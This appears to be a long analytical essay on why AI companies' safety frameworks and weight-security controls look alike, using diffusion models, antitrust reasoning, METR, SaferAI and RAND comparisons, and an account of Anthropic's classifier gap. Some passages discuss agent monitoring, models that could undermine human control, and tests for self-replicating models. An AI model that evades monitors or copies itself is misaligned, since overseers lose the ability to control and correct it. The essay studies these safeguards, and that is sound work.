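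Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, distinguished three reasons why members of a group behave alike. In an endogenous interaction, such as imitation, each member responds to what the others do. In a contextual interaction, each responds to what the others are like, as when a company tightens its security because its rivals are state-backed, regardless of which controls those rivals use. Correlated effects arise when members don't influence one another but behave alike because they have similar characteristics or face similar surroundings. Shared pressure and independent convergence are both correlated effects.

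A simple version of Manski's model shows why data on adoption can't tell these apart. Let *m* be the share of companies in a group that have a control, and *z* a company's own need for it. The probability that a company has the control is

β*m* + γ*z*

where β is the strength of imitation and γ is the strength of need. Since *m* is just the average of these probabilities, averaging over the group gives *m* = β*m* + γ*z̄*, where *z̄* is the average need. Therefore

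*m* = γ*z̄* / (1 − β)

Suppose 80% of developers have the control and all need it equally. Need alone might give each company an 80% chance of adopting it, with no imitation (β = 0). Or need might give each a 40% chance and imitation might double it (β = 0.5), since 0.4 / (1 − 0.5) is also 0.8. Both explanations predict the same data. Halving the need would also reduce adoption to 40% under both. But if one prominent company dropped the control for its own reasons, the others would follow only if companies imitate one another.

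Adding other groups, such as chip designers and banks, can help separate need from imitation, but Manski found that it does so only when average need differs between groups and companies within each group also differ in need. If all frontier developers have the same need and all banks have another, a difference between the groups may reflect either need or imitation. If need is unrelated to the group, every group has the same average adoption, so there is no difference to explain.

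All of this assumes that the researcher knows which companies watch which. A frontier developer may follow other frontier developers, its cloud provider, or the bank where its security chief used to work. Adoption data can't show which of these it follows. Manski pointed out that if a researcher relates each member's behaviour to the group's average, the coefficient is exactly one for any group, because the average is calculated from the members' behaviour. A researcher who guesses the group and then finds "imitation" in it has therefore made a claim that the data can't disprove.

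A company can't copy a control that doesn't exist yet, so dates might help show whether one company copied another. Manski accepted that a delay between one company's action and another's response solves the problem if the researcher already knows how long the delay is, but usually nobody knows. He noted that some studies assumed people respond to their contemporaries, others assumed a lag of a few years, and others a whole generation, typically without evidence.

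Companies that respond to the same event at different speeds can easily appear to be copying one another. Suppose a serious break-in becomes public on 1 March, and three companies start building a block on outbound traffic the next morning. One has simple systems and finishes in two weeks, another needs six, and the third needs ten. Their announcements arrive a month apart, so the first company looks like a leader and the other two look like imitators, though none of them looked at the others. Comparing the dates on which work began would reveal the shared cause, but companies rarely publish those dates.

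### Independent choices that look like diffusion

When neighbouring or similar governments adopted the same policy at around the same time, political scientists usually took this as evidence that the policy had spread between them, which they call diffusion. Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008), in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, tested that evidence with a mathematical model in which governments choose policies without knowing how well they will work, then choose again after learning more. In one version governments learn only from their own experience, and in the other they also learn from one another's. The two versions produced such similar patterns that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently.

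Adam (2016) followed this up with a computer simulation in *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*. Adam placed 49 imaginary states on a seven-by-seven grid, started them all with the worse of two policies, and let each one switch over ten rounds. Independent learners judged the policies by their own results, while social learners relied mainly on their neighbours' results. Adam ran each set-up 100 times.

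When states could see exactly how well a policy worked, independent learners were easy to tell apart from social learners. About 20% of the independent learners had the better policy at the end, against more than 90% of the social learners. Adam then added random errors to the results that states observed. Independent learners switched more often, because the errors sometimes made their old policy look worse than it was. A standard statistical test of whether a state is more likely to have a policy when its neighbours do found significant "diffusion" among these learners, even though they were designed never to look at their neighbours.

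The false result came from a single run, so it doesn't show how often the test goes wrong. It probably arose partly because adoption rose across the whole grid over time, which makes any state's policy resemble its neighbours'. The same problem could affect a study of AI companies, where most controls have also become more common across the whole field. Adam warned that the risk of a false result is greatest when a large share of the group adopts something within a short period.

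Adam proposed looking for reversals instead. With noisy information, only 4 of 4,900 independent learners changed policy twice, whereas about 63% of the social learners changed two or three times. These states went back and forth because they kept reacting to their neighbours' latest results. A company would show this pattern if it adopted a control, dropped it and brought it back, each time shortly after a rival did the same.

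I would be cautious about carrying that over, the more so because the simulated states could observe results at all.

A company can't easily see whether a rival's agent monitor works, so it has less to react to. Companies also seldom remove security controls, and a reversal may follow a change in the law or in management. Adam looked only at reversals under a stable government to exclude changes of this kind.

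Gilardi (2010) thought Volden and colleagues might have been "excessively gloomy" about how little evidence there was of governments learning from one another. But Gilardi agreed that the evidence usually didn't show whether policies spread through learning, competition or the wish to conform.

### Comparison groups, withdrawn pressure and records

Better evidence comes from comparing companies that differ in only one possible cause. To test the effect of a law, a researcher would compare developers it covers with developers that have the same technical problem but aren't covered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of companies using a particular control rises from 40% to 90% among those covered and from 40% to 60% among the rest. If both groups would have changed equally without the law, it accounts for 30 of the 50 percentage points by which the share rose among covered companies.

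That condition often fails. Uncovered companies may copy covered ones or expect the law to reach them soon, and either would make the law's effect look smaller than it was. With six companies in each group, one company's decision changes the result by 17 percentage points, so the comparison can support an argument but isn't enough evidence on its own.

Testing for imitation requires a different comparison, between companies that could have seen a rival's design and companies that couldn't. If a design was first published in June, a company that had built the same thing by May could not have copied the published version. The company might still have heard about the design from a new employee, so the researcher also needs hiring dates.

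When the pressure for a control ends, a company's decision to keep it is most informative if the control is expensive to maintain. Paying researchers to read transcripts every week, for example, is a continuing expense. If a customer's contract required the reading and the company continues it after the contract ends, the company probably values the work. Anyone studying the case has to check that people still read the transcripts, since the written policy may remain in place after they stop.

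The most direct evidence is a record of the decision. Manski concluded that evidence from behaviour alone was too weak to support strong conclusions, and that researchers also needed experiments and people's own accounts of why they acted. Researchers are not going to be able to assign security controls to AI companies at random, so they have to rely on accounts. Documents from the time, such as design proposals, code histories and minutes, are better than later interviews, because a company has an interest in remembering a design as its own. A proposal that cites a rival's report is strong evidence of where the design came from, though it doesn't prove that the company would have done nothing otherwise.

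### How antitrust courts draw the inference

Courts face a similar problem when competitors raise prices together. Companies may raise prices on the same day because their costs rose, because one followed another, or because they agreed to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade, so only the third case is illegal under it. Lawyers call the similar behaviour "parallel conduct" and the additional evidence that points to an agreement "plus factors".

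A case about film distributors shows how a shared cause can look like an agreement. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), a suburban Baltimore cinema complained that every distributor had refused to give it new releases. The US Supreme Court held that the matching refusals did not by themselves prove an agreement. Each distributor had a business reason to prefer the larger cinemas downtown.

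In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients. He asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on rival cinemas that showed their films later. The distributors largely went along. The Supreme Court had no direct evidence that they had agreed with one another, but it inferred an agreement because each knew that the others had received the same request, the new terms departed sharply from past practice, and a distributor that imposed them alone risked losing business.

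In antitrust law, common "plus factors", which help show that parallel conduct came from an agreement, are a motive to act together, conduct that would be against a company's interest if it acted alone, and signs of communication. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court also cited commentators who looked for parallel behaviour that would probably not result from chance, independent responses to common stimuli, or companies merely being aware of one another. Those three alternatives are close to the rival explanations for similar AI controls.

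The antitrust method is more useful for studying AI controls than the legal boundary is. The law allows a company to copy a rival's published price without any agreement, just as it allows companies to act independently, but a study of AI controls needs to distinguish copying from independent action. The plus factors also need adapting. The counterpart of conduct against self-interest is a control that makes no sense for a company's own systems. Such a control is evidence against independent convergence, but it could still come from a rival, an adviser or a regulator. An identical request to every company, like the letter in *Interstate Circuit*, can produce matching behaviour whether or not the companies also coordinate.

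### A procedure for one control

For example, a researcher could investigate an outbound-traffic block in this order, starting with the easy checks that can end the inquiry early.

1. Define the control narrowly, including its mechanism and the settings to compare, and write down what would count against each explanation. This needs technical descriptions detailed enough to separate a default block from a list of forbidden destinations.

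2. Establish when each company decided on the block, when it started work, when it switched the block on and when it told anyone. Public documents usually give only the last date. The others need code histories, internal tickets or an auditor with access.

3. Measure the base rate among comparable organisations, group related developers into lineages, and calculate the probability of the match. The data are a survey of outside firms, staff histories and lists of shared suppliers. If the match is unsurprising, there may be nothing more to explain.

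4. Collect every law, government request, contract, insurance condition and standard that mentioned such a block before the companies adopted it. Set aside the details that these texts fix, and note which companies each text applied to.

5. Compare the remaining arbitrary details, such as the exceptions to the block and the order of approvals. Count mismatches, treat settings that come bundled together as one, and use outside firms to estimate how common each choice is.

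6. If unusual details match, look for the earliest document that contains them and find out who had access to it. An older third-party text suggests a common source. A rival's document that the company had read before it started work suggests imitation.

7. Compare companies that faced the same technical problem under different rules, or with different knowledge of rivals' designs. Where a rule or contract has ended, check whether the block is still running, using network settings rather than the written policy.

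8. Read the records of the decision and interview the people who made it, preferably after the earlier steps have produced specific questions. Then report the odds between the explanations that remain, with the assumptions behind them, and leave two explanations tied if the evidence can't separate them.

An outsider can do most of steps 1 and 4, and some of steps 3, 5 and 6, from public texts. The companies keep the start dates, network settings and decision records internally.

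## How alike the published frameworks are

The twelve published safety frameworks cover much the same topics, but the companies' promises under each topic differ a lot. METR compared the frameworks' topics in December 2025 by recording which of nine elements each contained.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
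| Plans for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Security of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

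Full capability elicitation means testing a model to bring out everything it can do, so that the company doesn't underestimate it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine elements, while Cohere has four. Across all companies, 89 of the 108 possible entries (82%) are present.

METR set out to list what the frameworks have in common, so the choice of elements accounts for some of this agreement. The count also ignores how detailed each commitment is. NVIDIA has one entry under weight security for promising to restrict weights to essential staff at first and to have "rigorous security protocols". Amazon also has one entry, though its description is detailed enough to name the encryption standard.

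The table covers a single date, but it can be compared with METR's first edition, from August 2024. Every framework in that edition had capability thresholds, but by December 2025 three of the twelve had none. The frameworks had become less alike in this respect, probably because the group had grown rather than because any company had removed a threshold. A proper test of convergence would follow the same companies through successive versions of their frameworks.

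On a web page updated in July 2026, Anthropic says that the core requirements of the voluntary frameworks it works with overlap considerably. A company that gets similar requests from several outside groups has an obvious reason to publish a document with the same headings as other companies' documents, whatever its engineers think.

### One threshold, several definitions

Frameworks that all cover biological weapons can still set different thresholds for them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each have a threshold for a model that could help someone with a basic technical or scientific education make such a weapon. OpenAI and Microsoft limit this threshold to known kinds of weapon, while Anthropic does not. G42's threshold is for a model that could help someone with only introductory biology experience.

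The companies also measure the help a model gives against different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI, and Amazon compares the model with public research and existing tools, such as internet search. Amazon's baseline therefore rises as public tools improve, while OpenAI's stays fixed. If freely available tools already gave a novice most of the same help, a new model could cross OpenAI's threshold but remain below Amazon's.

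xAI does something else entirely. Its framework requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark. That is a test of whether the model refuses, so a very capable model could pass it by refusing reliably. METR counts this as a capability threshold along with the others, which is reasonable for a list of headings, but an engineer who had to implement xAI's threshold and Anthropic's would build two different tests.

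### What companies write about protecting weights

Eleven companies' frameworks aim to prevent unauthorised access to model weights, but they plan for different attackers. Anthropic's list of attackers includes criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. For high-risk models, Microsoft names most cybercrime groups and insiders. xAI names a motivated non-state actor. G42's highest security level is meant to withstand determined attempts with state support.

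These differences affect the choice of control. A hardware key does little against an employee who is entitled to have one, so a company worried about insiders also needs something like a second person's approval. A company worried mainly about outside criminals could reasonably leave that step out. So even "stop theft of the weights" may be too broad to show that two companies share a purpose.

The passages on weight security that METR quotes allow a comparison at all four levels of similarity:

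| Control | Heading | Purpose | Mechanism | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Seven companies name it or limit who has access | Keep unauthorised people from the weights | Varies from "essential personnel" to permission groups with hardware tokens | No approval counts or session limits |
| Audit log | Amazon and Microsoft mention logging | Security, without further detail | Network records at Amazon; logging on workstations at Microsoft | No retention periods |
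| Monitoring | Cohere and Amazon describe security monitoring | Detect and stop attacks | Automated detection; Amazon adds human experts | No coverage or alert thresholds |

The seven companies whose frameworks cover access control are OpenAI, Magic, Meta, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA. Meta limits access to a core research team for high-risk models and to a small number of experts for critical ones. Microsoft limits it to safety and security teams and core research teams. Cohere uses multifactor login, role-based permissions, and just-in-time access, which gives people permission only when they need it. These are all ordinary corporate security measures.

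The other four companies describe a result but don't specify how to achieve it. Google DeepMind, for example, recommends a security level for each dangerous capability and expects the measures behind each level to change substantially. Almost any access system could satisfy such a framework, including one identical to Amazon's.

Amazon and Microsoft both use the phrase "enhanced logging", but they mean different things by it. Amazon uses it for metadata about network traffic, including records of which internet addresses its machines look up, and describes this as current practice. Microsoft uses it for logging on hardened workstations, a likely requirement for models at its critical risk level. If someone copied a file of model weights, Amazon's records might show data going to an unfamiliar destination, while Microsoft's would be more useful for finding out what happened on the workstation.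 Neither company gives enough detail to tell whether its logs would identify an individual agent.

Cohere and Amazon describe monitoring for attacks on their systems. Magic also mentions continuous monitoring of its model's outputs for misuse. None of the quoted passages on weight security describes one model reviewing the work of the company's own agents. Google DeepMind comes closer in its section on misalignment, which sketches a level of reasoning ability at which monitoring a model's outputs, including its written reasoning, could no longer rule out that the model was undermining human control. The section does not describe how the monitor would be designed.

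The gaps don't mean much, because METR shortened many of the passages and companies also put details elsewhere. METR cut OpenAI's to six headings, including "Access Management" and "Auditing and Transparency". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a detailed appendix on monitoring internal use, with separate parts on offline monitoring, sandboxing and classifiers that block actions.

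### Low scores for documents with the same headings

The non-profit SaferAI assessed how much each of twelve frameworks commits its company to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the whole process. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations from the framework and the reasoning behind the grade.

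The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%.

The 82% presence rate and the 18% median score are compatible because they measure different things. Accountability is the clearest example. METR found this element in all twelve frameworks, but a framework can have a section on accountability without providing for a risk officer or an internal auditor. SaferAI looked for specific arrangements like these, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic got 75% for describing a similar position in detail, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft got 25% each for mentioning a related role. On internal audit, seven of the twelve companies scored zero.

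Nine frameworks have thresholds, but every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because the definition relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable criteria.

A company that matched the highest score any company achieved on each criterion would score 54%, which Stelling and colleagues call the peer ceiling. This is three times the median, and the gap suggests that the frameworks differ. Low scores alone don't show this, because twelve companies could all score 18% by making the same few commitments.

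Suppose two companies each earn 20% of the available marks. The peer ceiling is 20% if they earn them on the same criteria and 40% if they earn them on entirely different ones. In SaferAI's results, the ceiling is 20 percentage points above the score of Anthropic, the overall leader, because other companies did better than Anthropic on some criteria. So the weaker frameworks contain different commitments from the strongest one, and are not just shorter versions of it.

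Some of the 20 points may come from grading errors, though, because taking the highest of twelve scores favours generous grades as well as good frameworks. As an invented example, suppose no framework contains a certain measure, but graders mistakenly award 25% one time in ten. The average score on that criterion would be only 2.5%, but there would be a 72% chance that at least one company got 25% and raised the ceiling. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involves subjective judgement. Their reasoning for each score is published, so other researchers can check how often such errors occurred.

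The gap between the ceiling and the median also varies by subject. In governance, the ceiling is 75% and the median 20%. In risk treatment, which includes security against weight theft, the figures are 54% and 21%, and in risk analysis they are 39% and 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can take governance practices from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk may still be in development. If so, technical difficulty doesn't explain the gap in governance, because companies without a risk officer could copy the role from other industries.

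Some gaps look the same across the industry. Most companies scored near zero on committing to look for unidentified risks, and most offered research directions instead of specific safeguards against loss of control. Agent monitoring is partly a safeguard against loss of control, so its thin treatment in the frameworks may reflect an unsolved technical problem. Companies may also have read one another's documents and seen no need to go further. Shared omissions are harder to interpret than shared commitments because an omission leaves no wording that could show whether one company copied another.

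Vague wording makes the comparison harder still. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Of two companies with identical wording, one could pause and the other continue without either breaking its commitment.

### Changes since the comparisons

METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic has since replaced it with version 3.0, and was on version 3.4 by its August 2026 risk report. The blogger thezvi describes the new policy in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change its contents at any time. On that reading, METR's entry for Anthropic under conditions for halting development is out of date, and the current policy would need a new assessment.

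A company can also change a threshold without affecting a count like METR's. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, The Next Web reports. Anthropic accepts its models may give relevant threat actors significant help, but says they don't meet the new threshold. METR's table would look the same because the framework still has a threshold for these weapons, even though a model that met the old one may not meet the new one.

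Other companies besides Anthropic have revised their promises. The Future of Life Institute, an American AI safety think tank, publishes a semiannual index of AI companies. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the evaluators for the July 2026 edition accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments. Four leading companies loosening their frameworks could also be a worrying form of convergence.

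Stelling and colleagues had already identified one way this could happen. Several companies measure the risk from their models relative to what competitors are doing. If one company relaxes a safeguard because a rival's model is already available without it, a third company can cite both to justify doing the same. Each step follows the company's own policy, but after a few rounds every framework could permit something that none would have permitted at the start. Public revision histories with reasons would help show whether companies had reacted to one another or to new evidence about the risks, but Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened commitments without clear justification.

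The index grades companies rather than comparing their documents. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven researchers and governance experts assessed nine companies in six categories, including safety frameworks, risk assessment and information sharing. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, and no company received an A in any category.

These grades are poor evidence of similarity, because two companies can both get a C for different reasons. The assessors also relied on public data and information from the companies, so a company that discloses little may look worse than it is. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index's framework didn't suit its approach to developing models.

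### Eleven months without filters or alerts

Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes one such case in unusual detail. For eleven months, the company's bioweapon classifiers did not run on traffic from contractors whose job was to talk to models and rate their answers. The gap began in May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with those classifiers.

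Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) specifies that the log missing because of the internal-use flag was the log of alerts. The conversations survived, so Anthropic could investigate afterwards, but nobody watching for alerts during the eleven-month gap would have seen anything wrong.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the one METR compared, set conditions for giving trusted users a model with reduced safeguards. Anthropic was to decide who qualified and show that other controls, such as user vetting, monitoring and log retention, gave equivalent protection. The contractors got reduced safeguards by accident. Outside vendors vetted them, and many of those vendors had no screening that could stop even a low-level malicious actor. The policy covered this situation and listed sensible substitutes, but that didn't help because Anthropic didn't know the contractors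 had reduced safeguards.

More detailed documents did not reveal the problem either. Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off, and did not consider the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

To find out whether anyone had taken advantage, Anthropic ran its Claude Sonnet 5 model over the human messages in about 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 test transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. The results are fairly reassuring about misuse, as far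 as one model's flags can be trusted, but much less reassuring about the controls. Anthropic concluded that other similar problems were now more likely to exist.

Access control failed on the same platforms too. Anthropic confirmed in April 2026, after an outside tip, that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. The incident would fall outside a comparison of weight-security policies, because the contractors used the models without obtaining the weights.

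Anthropic says its audit logging is unfinished. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the company's plan to collect and centralise logs of all critical AI development activity and have AI search them for problems. Anthropic intends to have this in place by the time its models can greatly speed up AI research. A reader could easily mistake the plan for a description of a working system.

Outside review helps only if the reviewers can see more than the document. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed a different part of the August report for METR, using only Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A review on those terms can find weak arguments and missing evidence, but it would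 probably not have found a misplaced flag. Jurkovic and colleagues expect future reviews to have different terms.

According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic's practice may be better than theirs, worse or the same. Ranking Anthropic lower for disclosing the fault would give the others a reason to keep quiet. Anthropic says it disclosed these failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. If they do check and publish what they find, researchers will be able to compare how the controls work as well as how companies describe them.

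## Traces of copying and of common sources

The first three safety frameworks were not developed independently. Anthropic and Google DeepMind thanked METR for its help, and OpenAI linked to METR's proposal in its own document. Individual controls are harder to trace. The security levels for model weights clearly have a common source at two companies, but the outbound-traffic blocks could have come from many sources.

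### One proposal and three frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which proposed that every frontier developer write such a policy, came out a week later. METR was then called ARC Evals and belonged to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December, and Google DeepMind published the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024.

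Anthropic's acknowledgements indicate that the idea of a safety framework came from METR, then called ARC Evals, although Anthropic published first. Anthropic (2023) described its commitments as designed in the spirit of a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were still developing, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". In the announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UK's AI safety summit that the Alignment Research Center had first suggested such policies.

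*Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, published later by the companies' trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, gives a slightly different account. It dates the idea to late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published their frameworks and METR published "an initial primer on them", which makes METR sound like a commentator. Anthropic's acknowledgements are better evidence, because Anthropic wrote them at the time and gave the credit to someone else.

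METR asked for five components, and all three companies have something under each.

| METR's component | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | AI safety levels, modelled on biosafety levels | Four grades of risk, from low to critical | "Critical capability levels" |
| Protections | Containment and deployment measures for each level | Security and other safeguards matched to the grade | Separate scales for security and deployment |
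| Evaluation | Tests for early signs of the next level | Regular tests, recorded on a scorecard | "Early warning" tests |
| Response | Pause scaling or delay deployment | No deployment above medium risk, no further development above high | Put development or deployment on hold, or add other protocols |
| Accountability | A formal process for changing the policy | An internal advisory group and outside audits | Outside involvement, still to work out |

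This match in headings and purposes is weaker evidence than it looks, since a sensible engineer might come up with "test for danger, prepare safeguards, stop if they aren't ready" without help. The shared concern with self-replicating models is stronger evidence because it is more unusual. METR worried about models that could acquire resources, make copies of themselves and adapt to new obstacles. Anthropic made early signs of autonomous replication a threshold and developed the tests in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals. A model could reach OpenAI's "critical" grade for autonomy by surviving and replicating in the wild with minimal instruction. Google DeepMind's only autonomy threshold described a model that acquires resources and uses them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

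No other industry had a test for self-copying that AI companies could adopt. The Frontier Model Forum calls autonomous behaviour an entirely novel kind of risk without established ways to assess it. Three companies are therefore unlikely to have separately chosen self-copying as a risk to test for. The idea could also have come from commitments that the White House announced, in which METR notes that several of the companies had already promised to test for self-replication.

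A shared number is less useful as evidence of copying. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Three months later, OpenAI also used "hundreds of billions of dollars", but replaced thousands of deaths with severe harm to "many individuals". If a company writing independently were equally likely to choose any of four orders of magnitude, from billions to trillions, and a copier would keep the figure nine times in ten, the match would favour copying by 0.9 / 0.25, or 3.6 to 1. OpenAI's omission of the death toll reduces that ratio.

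The differences show that no company copied another's framework wholesale. Of the three companies, only OpenAI tracked persuasion as a separate risk. Google DeepMind began with biological weapons and left chemical, radiological and nuclear ones for later, while Anthropic and OpenAI grouped all four from the start. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) grouped all four and added a category for harmful manipulation, close to OpenAI's old persuasion category. These changes are convergence in Bennett's strict sense. But Google DeepMind had named the missing weapons as candidates in its first version and already tested for them, so its rivals' lists may have made little difference.

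### Credit, links and a government summit

The three companies acknowledged METR to different degrees. Anthropic named it as the originator. Google DeepMind thanked it for contributing expertise and cited its post alongside Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks. OpenAI recognised other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies and linked to METR's post. The link is good evidence that OpenAI had read METR's proposal before publishing its own framework, but it doesn't show that OpenAI took its design from the proposal.

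Governments were asking for much the same thing at the time. *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, describes an update that OpenAI issued on 26 October for the British summit. In the update, OpenAI announced that it was developing a Preparedness Framework and reported progress on voluntary commitments it had made in July. Anthropic, in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, welcomed the British government's support for the approach and said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. Google DeepMind used the British government's phrase, "Responsible Capability Scaling", instead of METR's, and listed a British government paper first among its four sources.

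OpenAI had at least three reasons to write a framework that autumn: METR had proposed one, Anthropic had published one, and a government was about to hold a summit on the subject. Knowing whether OpenAI began its work before 19 September would help a lot to judge which of these mattered, but the public documents show only that it had begun by 26 October.

This copying was done openly. METR hoped that more than one developer would adopt a policy within months, and that outsiders would then compare the results and improve them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) lists "exportable" as one of three qualities risk governance should have. For Galton's problem, the three frameworks therefore count as much closer to one independent decision than to three. The later frameworks have even less claim to independence, because their writers could read three published examples.

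### RAND's security levels

RAND, an American research organisation, gave the companies terms for discussing how to protect weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. It then listed ways to steal weights, 38 by the count in Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, and asked experts how feasible each would be for each class.

The five security levels follow from the five classes of attacker. *Securing AI from exfiltration* summarises the scale as running from level 1, which should hold against low-skill attackers with few resources, to level 5, which should hold against the most expert nation states. Levels 2, 3 and 4 cover, in order, opportunistic professionals, organised criminals and insiders, and the routine operations of capable states. RAND also gave a benchmark for each level, listing measures that would probably be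 enough to meet it. A company can thus adopt the goal of withstanding a class of attacker without adopting the measures RAND listed.

In September 2023, Anthropic based its summary of security commitments on what it called a forthcoming report by Sella Nevo of RAND, Dan Lahav of the security firm Pattern Labs, and others. The final version of the report appeared in 2024. As with METR's proposal, the borrower published first, so anyone going by publication dates would wrongly conclude that RAND followed Anthropic.

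The first Google DeepMind framework cites RAND's 2023 interim report and translates each of its own security levels into RAND's. Google's level 1 corresponded roughly to RAND's level 3, its level 3 to RAND's level 4, and its level 4 to RAND's level 5. By version 3.0, Google DeepMind had dropped the translation and adopted RAND's numbering, so Google's level 3 now means RAND's level 3. It added in a footnote that it was adopting only RAND's goals and principles.

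That footnote shows how deep the resemblance goes, which one usually has to guess. Two companies that both aim for "RAND level 3" share a purpose because of a common source, but the shared number isn't evidence that they share a mechanism. The number can also mislead anyone comparing versions, because "level 3" is a lower standard in Google's 2025 document than in its 2024 document.

RAND's report drew partly on the companies themselves. Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies and four more had worked at frontier organisations, and RAND relied heavily on the interviews for its benchmarks. The report also cited Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks as examples of policies that needed a shared language for security. One company could therefore describe its own measure to RAND in an interview, and a second could adopt it from the report as independent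 expert advice, without knowing that it was copying a rival.

A small circle of people was involved in this work. METR credits Christiano with much of the thinking behind responsible scaling policies, Anthropic consulted him on its tests, and RAND thanks him for his contributions. RAND also thanks Vijay Bolina, and Google DeepMind thanks him in its first framework. Christiano was among the first trustees of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, as was Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive and a co-author of its interim report.

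### A second person and a hardened workstation

Two details of weight security can be followed further down, to the level of mechanism.

Anthropic's requirement that a second employee approve access to weights goes back at least to its 2023 summary of RAND's draft, which called for "multi-party controls" against insiders. In 2024 Google DeepMind described a security level at which its tools would stop people outside the core research team from accessing weights on their own authority, and matched that level to RAND's levels 3 to 4. A common source looks likely, but a good part of the match is explained by how common such controls already were outside AI. When Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced two-party authorisation, it described the control as an example of best practice at other security-conscious organisations. Banks and armed forces have long required two people for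 dangerous or valuable operations.

The other detail is the phrase "enhanced logging". Google DeepMind's 2024 framework includes "hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging" at its third security level, and Microsoft's later framework also uses the phrase for hardened workstations. Amazon uses it for network records, so the phrase alone is weak evidence of a link. Its use for the same kind of machine suggests that Microsoft's writers had read Google's text or that both had read a third one. Searching older security documents for the same pairing could help decide between these explanations. Even a proven link would only concern what the companies wrote.

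### Outbound-traffic blocks as a test

The idea behind restricting outbound traffic is simple enough that several people could have had it independently. RAND pointed out in 2024 that the large size of the weights makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. Anthropic's 2023 summary of RAND's draft measures does not include a limit on outbound traffic.

| When it became public | Company | Control | What it restricts |
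|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Bandwidth limit | How fast data can leave environments that hold weights |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | "Deny-by-default" rule | External connections, which need approval |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Default block on computing clusters | All outbound traffic to destinations nobody has allowed |

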